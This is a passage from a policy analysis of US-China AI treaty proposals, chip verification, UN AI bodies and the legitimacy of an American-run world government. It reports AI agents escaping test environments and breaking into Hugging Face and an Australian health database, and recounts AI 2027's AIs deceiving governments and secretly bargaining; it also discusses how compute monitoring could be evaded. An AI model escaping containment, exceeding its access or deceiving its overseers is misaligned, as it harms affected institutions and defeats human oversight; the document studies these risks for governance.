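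Each country would keep regulating its own companies, with no global regulator. Companies would have to publish nearly all their research, and Kokotajlo told Axios that model weights would be the only exception. If one government found another's research dangerous, the two would discuss it and perhaps agree on a ban. The governments would raise the limit on AI's abilities at the same rate, then pause in the mid-2030s when AI matched the best human experts.

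In *Introducing Plan A*, other countries would join later as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it produced in return for obeying the rules. The essay describes their inclusion as a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo described a slightly broader agreement that would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

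Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate a 5 to 20% chance that something like Plan A happens. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports lower estimates of 3 to 15% from individual authors, and Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already revised his own. Friedman also reports the project's estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with the 5 to 20% estimate, this implies about a 3 to 10% chance that governments adopt an agreement and it works for a decade.

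### How the checks would work

A chip registry can begin at the factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine essential for producing them. Inspectors at a small number of sites could therefore record each new chip and follow it to a licensed data centre.

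Under MIRI's draft, members would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, with serial numbers where possible. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Companies would still own the chips, although some would have to move them to a monitored building and use them remotely.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about a site with 1,000 and think one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Governments would have to combine sales records with electricity data, interviews with technicians, intelligence and surprise visits.

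Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. With current methods, training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does. Slow cables between the chips would therefore let a company serve its customers but not train a new model. Inspectors could compare a data centre's power use and heat with the work its owner declared, and repeat some of that work to check the results.

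Inspectors would not have to repeat many jobs. If 1% of declared jobs were false and inspectors repeated 300 chosen at random, the chance of missing every false one would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. They would also need the power measurements, because repeating declared jobs would not reveal undeclared ones.

New chips could eventually do some of the monitoring. MIRI's draft allows for a remote switch that would let the Executive Council disable chips whose use it could not verify. *Article VII*, a commentary on a closely related draft treaty, warns that owners could probably get around today's remote monitoring. Until the technology improves, inspectors would have to stay on site or keep the chips switched off. Scher and colleagues think reliable monitoring built into chips is two to five years away.

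### How the checks could fail

A government could understate how many chips it had at the start, and every later check would then rely on a false total. It could also build chips at a secret factory. Most countries would find it very hard to build such a factory without foreign machines, but China already has a growing chip industry.

Better algorithms are probably a greater threat than either, because they would make small hidden sites more useful every year. Developers might also improve AI by giving existing models more computing power when they answer questions, which a limit on training would not prevent. Scher and colleagues admit that such a shift would make their treaty less effective.

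Inspections could also expose commercial or military secrets, so a government might keep inspectors out of a site even if it was obeying the rules. MIRI's draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. This makes agreement easier, but a government that wanted to cheat would choose those sites to do it.

Much of the equipment does not exist yet. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project itself judges that core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring either has not started or is not on track, yet the scenario moves from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate of less than $10 billion for the first equipment, plus 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

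Effective monitoring would also give governments a great deal of power over their own citizens. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that governments could read almost everything people asked AI to do. Plan A promises full privacy only for computing power equal to 100,000 H100s, out of a total of as many as a hundred billion. Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be even worse under all but one of the alternatives the team had compared, and that Plan A would still work if it allowed much more private use. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* also rejects the comparison with a "global panopticon". Governments need not read what users write to check chips, but one with access to the machines would be tempted to, and Plan A has no strong means of preventing it.

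### Settling disputes by threat

Even if inspections let each government see exactly what the other is doing, the two could still disagree about whether it was safe. Plan A gives an example in which a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators approve, but American regulators want a ban. The dispute reaches the President, who calls Xi Jinping. "They bargain and threaten. They yell at each other." Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. More generally, countries ban a practice when most of them think it unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

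If bargaining fails, each side can destroy much of the other's computing power. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Friedman describes a proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, within easy reach of the rival. Kokotajlo wants data centres built under the deal destroyed if the deal fails, because otherwise a new race would begin with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the old one.

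*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A leaves out the main purpose of agreements, which is to produce results that differ from those of a pure contest of strength. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is supposed to do this. Plan A has elaborate rules for monitoring a rival and for destroying its computers, but none for settling a disagreement before it reaches that point. The critic doubts that this is an oversight, since the United States and China would probably reject each other's preferred procedure and neither would let third countries break a tie.

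Kokotajlo answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still preferred its choice. He would welcome a better procedure, but thinks open research and mutual vulnerability would be much better than the present situation even if governments had to "muddle through" each case. In the interview, he compared the arrangement to the American-Soviet alliance of the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact.

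Wartime cooperation shows that rivals can work together without detailed rules while they have a common enemy. Such cooperation may not last once the enemy is defeated, as the atomic talks of 1946 began less than a year after the war ended and soon failed. An AI danger that experts dispute would also be a less obvious common enemy than Nazi Germany was.

The critic replied that the lack of structure would make governments less willing to sign. Each would be giving its rival power over much of its economy, which the rival might use for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Suppose both economies have an output of 100, and losing their data centres would reduce US output by 40 and Chinese output by 20. Destroying the data centres in both countries would leave China a third richer than the United States, so a Chinese leader who cared mainly about relative power might be willing to start the destruction.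 Nuclear deterrence also relies on radar that can detect a launch, whereas governments would have to judge an AI danger from the advice of experts who disagree.

The objection is right that there is a gap but overstates how hard it is to fill. MIRI's draft treats the two countries equally and needs no third country to break ties, because each can veto any change. The permanent members of the Security Council have worked under a similar rule since 1945. The difficulty for Plan A is deciding whether a new method is allowed before the two countries agree on it. Banning it until both agree to allow it would let either country halt progress, while allowing it until both agree to ban it would let either continue with something the other considers dangerous. A temporary ban might be an acceptable compromise, but the two would still have to decide what happened when it expired.

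### Whether visibility would produce a deal

Friedman objects more broadly that Plan A rests on a mistaken assumption that being able to see what a rival is doing is a reason to reach an agreement with it. Both countries may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms the United States is most likely to reject. Chinese leaders would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

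A METR researcher who would welcome open research concedes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that this openness would require the United States to give up a huge part of its lead and force very powerful companies to surrender most of their valuable secrets. The researcher expects a more limited system in which outside auditors examine the companies.

Whether a deal is possible depends heavily on how dangerous the leading country thinks the race is. A US president might value winning the race at 100, parity with China at 60, and defeat or catastrophe at zero. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, so the deal is worth 0.85 × 60 = 51. If the president expects to win 80% of the time when no catastrophe occurs, racing is worth 80 × (1 − c), where c is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe. The deal is then better only if c exceeds about 36%.

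Kokotajlo thinks AI is more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, and would choose the deal on these figures. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% risk of extinction should be enough to justify a deal. That risk would not be enough for this president unless the president regarded extinction as far worse than losing to China.

With the same values and a 20% chance of winning, China would prefer the deal however safe the race was. But Chinese leaders may not think they are so far behind, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China already leads in robots, batteries and electricity. Kokotajlo accepts that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but says it would strengthen America's. Friedman adds that the Communist Party might understand the danger and still prefer its own weaker AI to a system that exposed its research and limited its armed forces.

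Domestic politics would be difficult too. A US president can't reorganise private data centres and bind the country for ten years alone, because Congress, the courts and the next election would all be obstacles. China can direct its companies more easily but has much less experience of independent audits. Friedman thinks Plan A gives each government the other's strengths. Chip-making countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also want something in return for cooperating.

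Friedman would start with narrow promises, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. MIRI's draft also has a staged version that begins with transparency. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US-China AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. According to CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the two governments were due to resume that dialogue. Their 2026 arrangement on AI incidents is far more modest than either treaty. Small steps are easier to accept, but they may not be completed before superintelligence arrives, which the AI Futures Project expects within a few years.

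### What China's consent would cost the United States

Neither plan would give the United States the control it has at the end of AI 2027. Under MIRI's draft, it could block any decision but would need China's agreement to make one. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks. Under Plan A, Chinese companies would have time to catch up, and Chinese inspectors would work inside American data centres.

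These concessions are needed to get China's signature. A Chinese government that expected to lose the race might accept slightly worse terms than the United States got, but it would gain nothing by signing a treaty that put it under American control. Dominance is therefore the first thing the United States would have to give up. In AI 2027, the United States keeps its dominance only because China's own AI betrays the Chinese government.

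Most other countries would have two dominant members above them instead of one. Britain, France and Russia can each veto Security Council action, but would start with no vote on MIRI's Executive Council. Scher and colleagues accept that these countries would join only if it suited them. Giving them seats might win their support, but each new seat would bring another veto.

Joint control would also make a later American takeover harder, since China would probably notice a large secret project before it succeeded. Around 2040 in Plan A, once the AIs are reliably aligned, governments give them the final say over dangerous decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Countries or companies would probably choose the values of their own AIs, which would then bargain with one another. If American AIs had more resources to bargain with, the United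 States could regain some of the advantage it gave up in the treaty.

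## The UN's AI bodies and the American refusal of global governance

MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A would put the United States and China in charge of AI and leave the UN with little to do. Many other governments want the UN to lead. In 2025 its members created a scientific panel and an annual conference on AI, and in the autumn of 2026 some of them also asked for a treaty or binding oversight. The United States controls the world government in the AI 2027 scenario, but it now opposes giving the UN any authority over AI, which makes it one of the countries least willing to form such a government.

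### A panel that reports and a conference that talks

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. Its 39 experts looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the G7's, and found that seven countries belonged to all of them while 118 belonged to none. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommends a scientific panel, a regular conference of governments, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office at the UN. The experts also considered an agency that could inspect and enforce, but did not yet recommend one.

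In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) credit the report with moving the debate from principles to institutions. They belong to a policy group that had proposed such a panel, but the claim is fair, because governments acted on the first two recommendations within a year. In September 2024 the UN's members promised to create both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a legally non-binding political declaration, and the General Assembly created them in August 2025.

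| | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 experts, who serve as individuals for three years | All UN members, joined by companies, researchers and campaign groups |
| Task | Summarise research in a yearly report and shorter briefs | Exchange views once a year |
| Subject | Non-military AI | Non-military AI |
| Money | Existing UN resources and donations | Existing UN resources and donations |
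| Binding force | None | None |

Neither body can give a government orders, inspect a data centre or fine a company. The Panel's reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the Panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

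The Panel works quickly by UN standards and has so far avoided the long delays of the climate panel's reports. It published a preliminary report in July 2026, less than a year after the Assembly created it. In September it described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments that July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its main weakness is limited access to information, because it summarises existing research and so depends on what companies and outside evaluators choose to publish.

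The Dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, with more than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries attending (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). Guterres later noted that 111 of those countries, about two thirds, had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). That is a good argument for using the UN, but a meeting of this size can't negotiate much. If 163 delegations shared two six-hour days equally, each would have less than five minutes to speak.

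Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the summer's alarm about AI was unlikely to change anything significant at the UN in the short run. The members will review the Panel and the Dialogue in 2027 or 2028 and could use the review to strengthen them. Any member can propose another Assembly resolution before then, but it would only be a recommendation.

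### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

The Security Council, unlike the Panel and the Dialogue, could issue binding orders about AI. On September 23, 2026, it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency, argued that the subject was the Council's business because AI spreads expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

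Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He warned of catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. An American-run world government would be an extreme case of concentrated power, even if it prevented the other two dangers.

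Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also asked governments to cooperate. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what AI can do and a fast system for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested starting with ways for states to evaluate advanced models and with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. These requests fall far short of a world authority but go further than the American government was willing to go.

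Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. He had taken the same position at the Council a year earlier. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praises that earlier speech and summarizes it as a refusal to let the UN dictate American policy.

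Russia was also reluctant to accept an international authority. Its deputy ambassador said that states should decide at national level how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue must be between governments and rest on consensus, according to Shang and Tan's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. France wanted common rules and a global mechanism within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary spoke mainly about what governments should require of companies. Even if the United States changed its position, Russia could still veto a binding resolution in the Security Council.

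### Why China prefers the UN

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same meeting that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. He called for a global framework with broad consensus and a stronger voice for developing countries, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Gold (2026) observes in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with Xi Jinping's position.

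China gives up little by supporting the UN. A framework that needs broad consensus can't easily bind a country that objects, and China has a veto in the Security Council. Fu also said that countries have a right to choose their own AI technology, and criticised exclusive groups that force them to take sides. This was plainly a complaint about American efforts to organise the chip supply chain without China. According to Xinhua, he offered to coordinate rules and standards and to cooperate in emergencies, but did not mention international inspectors.

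China has also set up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Fu described it as the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI and invited more countries to join. China can therefore support the UN while building another forum where it will have more influence, much as the United States has done with its own partners.

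China's position affects the feasibility of a UN body for AI under United States control. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. If the United States one day wanted a UN body with some authority over AI, China would already be publicly committed to the UN's role, but it would also have spent several years arguing that no country should dominate such a body.

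### The proposals of autumn 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's opening debate in September, up from five speeches four years earlier. Finland and Norway led a declaration that AI must stay under human control. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries signed it. The declaration called for binding international oversight by governments but is not itself binding.

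In a speech on September 26, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked countries to explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He thought it was too late to call for a halt because of great-power rivalry and the money at stake. He also suggested an institution that could do for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) does for telephone networks and the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Turkey's president also asked for a common legal framework.

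A framework convention lets countries agree in stages. The first treaty sets out aims and creates regular meetings, and later treaties, usually called protocols, add specific limits. Each country decides whether to join each protocol. Governments signed a convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed just two years later to limit the chemicals that damage it. They signed a convention on climate change in 1992, but the first binding emissions targets did not take effect until 2005.

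The ozone negotiations went quickly partly because only a few companies made the chemicals and partly because the United States wanted limits. Few companies build the most advanced AI, but the United States does not want limits on it. Garekar gives the climate convention as the model for Singapore's idea, but Trump ordered the United States to leave that convention in January 2026.

Other countries could write an AI convention without the United States, but it might resemble the treaty banning nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted for that treaty, and no nuclear-armed country has joined it. An AI treaty that the United States refused to join would not bind the country with most of the world's AI computing power.

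At a summit in Barbados on November 23, Guterres urged governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common testing methods, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, with help for countries that could not afford to implement these measures. The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies must also be accountable, as companies are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy.

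A year is very short for a negotiation among 193 countries, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. He may have meant the deadline mainly to put pressure on governments. His list also does not specify who would conduct the independent oversight or what would happen to a company that failed it. Governments disagree most on these two questions.

Two other leaders at the Barbados summit had ideas that might work without American consent. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted governments to require, as a condition of sale, a "kill switch" that they could use to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

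Macron's idea uses the same kind of market pressure as Trager's proposal to certify countries. The European Union could probably pressure American companies effectively, because they would not want to lose so many customers, but Barbados could not do so alone. The United States could retaliate, and in 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

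Britain wants to work through the G20, which it will lead in 2027. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", as the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China and most other countries with large AI industries, and an agreement there would need the consent of far fewer governments than one at the UN. But the G20 decides by consensus and cannot enforce its decisions, and most of the world's countries are not members. To get American agreement, Britain might have to accept a text that placed very few obligations on American companies.

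### What the United States has accepted instead

The American government prefers promises from companies at home and agreements with chosen partners abroad. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected a global framework for AI and urged countries to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He was speaking at a summit of Pax Silica, a group the United States organised to secure the AI supply chain.

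Trump's statements on AI became less dismissive during the autumn, but not about the UN. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On September 22 he rejected any international scheme to govern AI in his speech to the General Assembly. A week later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading companies. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes the accord as mainly self-regulation. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

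The accord is voluntary, but the White House has since added deadlines. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Guterres also wants outside audits, among other checks, but under the American arrangement the companies choose the auditors and answer to Washington. Other countries have no say, although their citizens use the same models.

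In September the United States also made what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. Officials from the two countries had held their first formal dialogue on AI in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

An agreement about incidents can be useful without limiting anyone's AI. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese government database, as one did in Australia, Chinese officials would have to judge whether the American government had sent it. A quick and credible warning might stop them from retaliating. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a comparable agreement about their navies in 1972, without either side giving up any ships. Their ships had been harassing each other at sea and sometimes colliding, so the two governments agreed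 on signals and rules for keeping clear, and their officers met every year to discuss violations.

Bengio and Altman had both asked the Security Council for shared reporting of incidents, and Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Stokel-Walker that monitoring incidents was a good task for the UN. Incident reporting is probably the easiest part of AI governance to agree on, because every government wants to know about accidents elsewhere. It would give the UN far less power than an authority that could order the United States or China to stop a project.

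### The UN's weak position

The United States has been withdrawing from other parts of the UN. It left the World Health Organization in January 2026 and is due to leave UNESCO, which produced the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, at the end of December. The order that took it out of the climate convention covered 66 international organisations, nearly half of them connected to the UN. But the United States has stayed in the ITU, which has an American secretary-general and sets technical standards that American companies use. Its participation therefore seems to depend on whether an organisation helps American industry or might restrain it.

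At the start of 2026 the United States owed about $2.2 billion to the UN's regular budget, most of the total owed by all members. The Panel and the Dialogue rely on the UN's existing resources, so the shortage affects them too. The United States could eventually lose its General Assembly vote because of the arrears, but it would keep its Security Council veto, which matters far more to it.

By December 4 the Security Council had held ten straw polls without agreeing on who will succeed Guterres as secretary-general in 2027, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). A candidate needs nine votes and no veto. In the last poll, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had eleven supporters, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight, and one permanent member opposed her. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said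 the Council might have to make "contingency plans".

One candidate for Secretary-General has called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, AFP reported in September (*Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). A Secretary-General can draw attention to such a proposal and bring governments together to discuss it, but cannot adopt it for them. The United States can veto any candidate, which gives it some influence over how hard the next Secretary-General will push for AI regulation.

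Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body in which the whole world is represented. But much of the trust countries place in the UN depends on its weakness. Whoever dominates AI, small countries can safely support a Panel that only publishes reports and a Dialogue that only hosts discussions. They would look much more closely at who holds votes and vetoes if the UN could shut down data centres. An American government that took over the UN's name would be trusted less than the UN is now, because many countries value the UN as a place where the United States can't decide everything.

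### Whether a crisis could change American policy

American hostility to global governance is weaker evidence against the AI 2027 ending than it first appears. Kratsios objects to other countries governing American AI, but in AI 2027 the United States governs other countries and cannot be limited against its will. The current administration also seems willing to use the UN's authority when it can write the terms. It rejects UN rules on AI, but it asked the Security Council to endorse the Board of Peace, which Trump chairs.

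American policy on the UN and AI has also changed quickly before. In March 2024 the Biden administration sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. Eighteen months later, after Trump's election, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI. Another election could reverse the policy again, even without a crisis.

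A crisis might change the American position much faster. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan ten months after it dropped atomic bombs on Japan. In 2001 President George W. Bush's administration rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in March and a plan to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons in July. But seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1373, which the same administration had drafted. The resolution legally required every country to freeze terrorists' assets and make financing terrorism a crime, and it had no end date.

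In June 2026, abrupt action by the US government made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026). Users in other countries lost access, and their governments had no say. After a serious attack by an AI system, an American president might well want similar control over models built in other countries, and a binding Security Council resolution would be one way to get it.

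Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that this would happen. The attack on Hugging Face was alarming enough to bring AI company executives to the Security Council, but the United States responded with a voluntary accord with companies. A worse crisis might produce stricter rules at home and still no role for the UN. It could also intensify the race, as the Korean War did when it turned Americans from world federation towards rearmament. Much would depend on whose AI caused the damage. If it were American, Congress could deal with the company directly. If it were Chinese, or a model that anyone could download, the United States would have much more reason to want rules that applied everywhere.

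Resolution 1373 also passed easily because all five permanent members saw terrorists as a common enemy and gave up little by acting against them. A resolution that limited advanced AI would restrict the permanent members' own companies and armed forces. China would veto a version that preserved an American lead, and the United States would veto one that didn't. The two might agree more easily to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small states, because that wouldn't restrict their own projects. A crisis could therefore produce binding rules for most of the world within weeks, but the United States would share control of those rules with China in the Security Council.

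## Could such a government be legitimate?

Frightened countries might quickly obey a world government formed in a crisis, but their obedience would not show that it had a right to rule. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing those who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has this right.

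Legitimacy can mean that a government has the right to rule or that people believe it does, and a government can have one without the other. An AI with secret instructions to improve public opinion, like the one in AI 2027, could make a world government popular whether or not that government deserved it. A fair government could be unpopular, for example because it made rich countries pay for poor ones. Opinion polls measure only the belief, so the right to rule needs a separate argument.

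Legitimacy also requires less than justice does. A tax office can have the right to collect an unfair tax, and citizens who object should usually campaign to change the tax instead of ignoring the office. Buchanan and Keohane look for a minimum standard because people disagree about what justice requires, and because progress towards justice needs working institutions.

### Kant, Rawls, Nagel and Cabrera on a world state

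Critics of world government argue that it is infeasible, undesirable or unnecessary, according to *World Government*. Kant mainly objected that it would be undesirable. He warned that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so one power ruling everyone would become a "soulless despotism", which would finally collapse into anarchy. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he preferred a league that could not coerce its members.

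Kleingeld's *Approaching Perpetual Peace* argues that Kant kept a world federation as the ideal and denied only that anyone may force states into it, though many readers conclude that he rejected a world state altogether. People without any law gain even from a harsh government, since they had no secure rights before, but states already give their citizens some rights. If states could force one another into a union, the strongest would set the terms and might destroy those rights. Kleingeld adds that the objection to force applies even if the union would treat people better than their own rulers do, because people may want to be rid of a despot without wanting to join that union.

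Kant's rules for peace also forbid much of what happens in AI 2027. He prohibits signing peace treaties with secret reservations that could lead to a future war, acquiring another state by exchange or purchase, and forcibly interfering in another state's constitution. The decoy treaty and the AIs' secret bargain over China's government would both break these rules. Kant does leave room for a leader. He hoped that a powerful and enlightened republic would become the centre of a growing federation whose other members would keep their freedom.

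In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls followed Kant in expecting a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil strife as regions fought for autonomy. Rawls asked what terms the representatives of different peoples would accept if they didn't know how large or strong their own people were. They might agree to some inequality, with larger peoples contributing more to a shared institution and getting more from it. But a representative who was as likely to speak for Kenya as for the United States would have little reason to accept permanent American control. Kleingeld objects that Rawls used Kant's authority to avoid discussing whether a federal world government would be desirable, even though Kant thought it was desirable.

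Thomas Nagel is willing to begin with an unjust government. *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, a reply to his 2005 article "The Problem of Global Justice", summarizes his thesis that there is no justice outside the state, and so no global justice without a global state. In passages that Ella (2023) quotes in *Nagel's Theory of an Illegitimate Global Power Regime*, Nagel observes that within countries "illegitimacy preceded legitimacy", because unjust rulers first concentrated power and their subjects could then contest it. He expects global institutions to start in a form that the most powerful countries find tolerable, and the United States, as the most powerful, would tolerate a world government it controlled.

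Nagel's argument depends on subjects being able to challenge the power once it exists. European kings had to bargain with parliaments partly because they needed taxes and soldiers, and a government with a robot army would need much less of either. Even if Nagel is right that illegitimate regimes come first, his argument gives their rulers no right to rule.

Nagel thinks citizens owe one another justice because they must both obey common rules and share responsibility for them. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of Pomona College course notes, asks whether this view would weaken the case for equality in a monarchy, where subjects are less responsible for the rules, and calls that result perverse. By the same reasoning, a world government controlled by the United States might owe non-Americans less because it had given them no vote.

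Defenders of a democratic world state want its people to have a vote from the start. Luis Cabrera argued in 2006 for a world state as a way to achieve global justice and insisted that it be democratic (Ghassim and Pauli 2024, *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*). David Held argued that people need democratic control over global decisions because so many of the decisions that affect their lives are now global. Daniel Deudney proposed a less democratic and more limited union, in which states would restrain one another from the most dangerous uses of force. An American-run government would satisfy none of the three, because most of its subjects could not vote its leaders out and nobody could restrain the United States.

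Buchanan and Keohane doubt that global democracy is possible yet. No worldwide public discusses common problems, many of the states that would form the federation are undemocratic, and a good democracy needs a free press and protection for minorities as well as elections. They therefore propose a standard that an institution could meet without a world electorate.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

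The standard's first condition is that democratic states that respect their citizens' rights should keep consenting to the institution. A dictatorship's consent adds nothing, because a ruler with no right to rule cannot pass that right on. Even the consent of democracies is not enough, since a weak country may have no realistic way to refuse and officials will later make many decisions that no voter approved.

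The institution should also pass three tests of substance:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** It must not persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get. Its claim to rule weakens if a feasible and morally acceptable alternative would do significantly better.
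- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct must not differ grossly from its declared procedures and goals. In the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food under sanctions, more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the UN did not follow its own procedures for accountability.

Finally, outsiders need enough information to judge whether the institution passes these tests, and a chance to dispute who holds it to account and by what standards. Ordinary accountability is not enough. The World Bank has answered closely to its largest donors, but this did not guarantee the people affected by its decisions any real say.

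Buchanan and Keohane weigh the three substantive tests together, and no single test is decisive. An institution that fails one or two might still be legitimate if no feasible alternative exists, having no institution would be bad enough, and it is able and willing to correct its faults.

The standard was designed for bodies such as the IMF and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which do not try to monopolise armed force. A world government with its own robot army should have to meet at least as high a standard.

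### Testing the government in AI 2027

Consent depends most on how the government was formed. China's old government was deceived, so its signature was not real consent. Germany or India could give real consent if their parliaments could refuse without losing AI and income their people had come to rely on. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states could reaffirm such treaties periodically, so a bad founding might be repairable. If voters learned of the secret bargain ten years later and chose to stay when they could have left, the government would have a much better claim to rule them.

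Whether such a government is morally acceptable depends mainly on what it does once in power. The Chinese coup might be a serious wrong, but the test is whether injustice persists. A government that kept the peace and ended poverty would do better on basic rights than many governments do today.

Comparative benefit is harder to judge because it depends on the alternative. The government would be enormously valuable compared with another arms race between superintelligences, but much worse than a similar government in which everyone had a vote. The United States could create a government with votes for everyone if it wanted to, so American refusal would be the main reason it was infeasible. Ghana could reasonably cite that refusal as a reason to support the only world government on offer, but the United States could not use it to justify its own rule.

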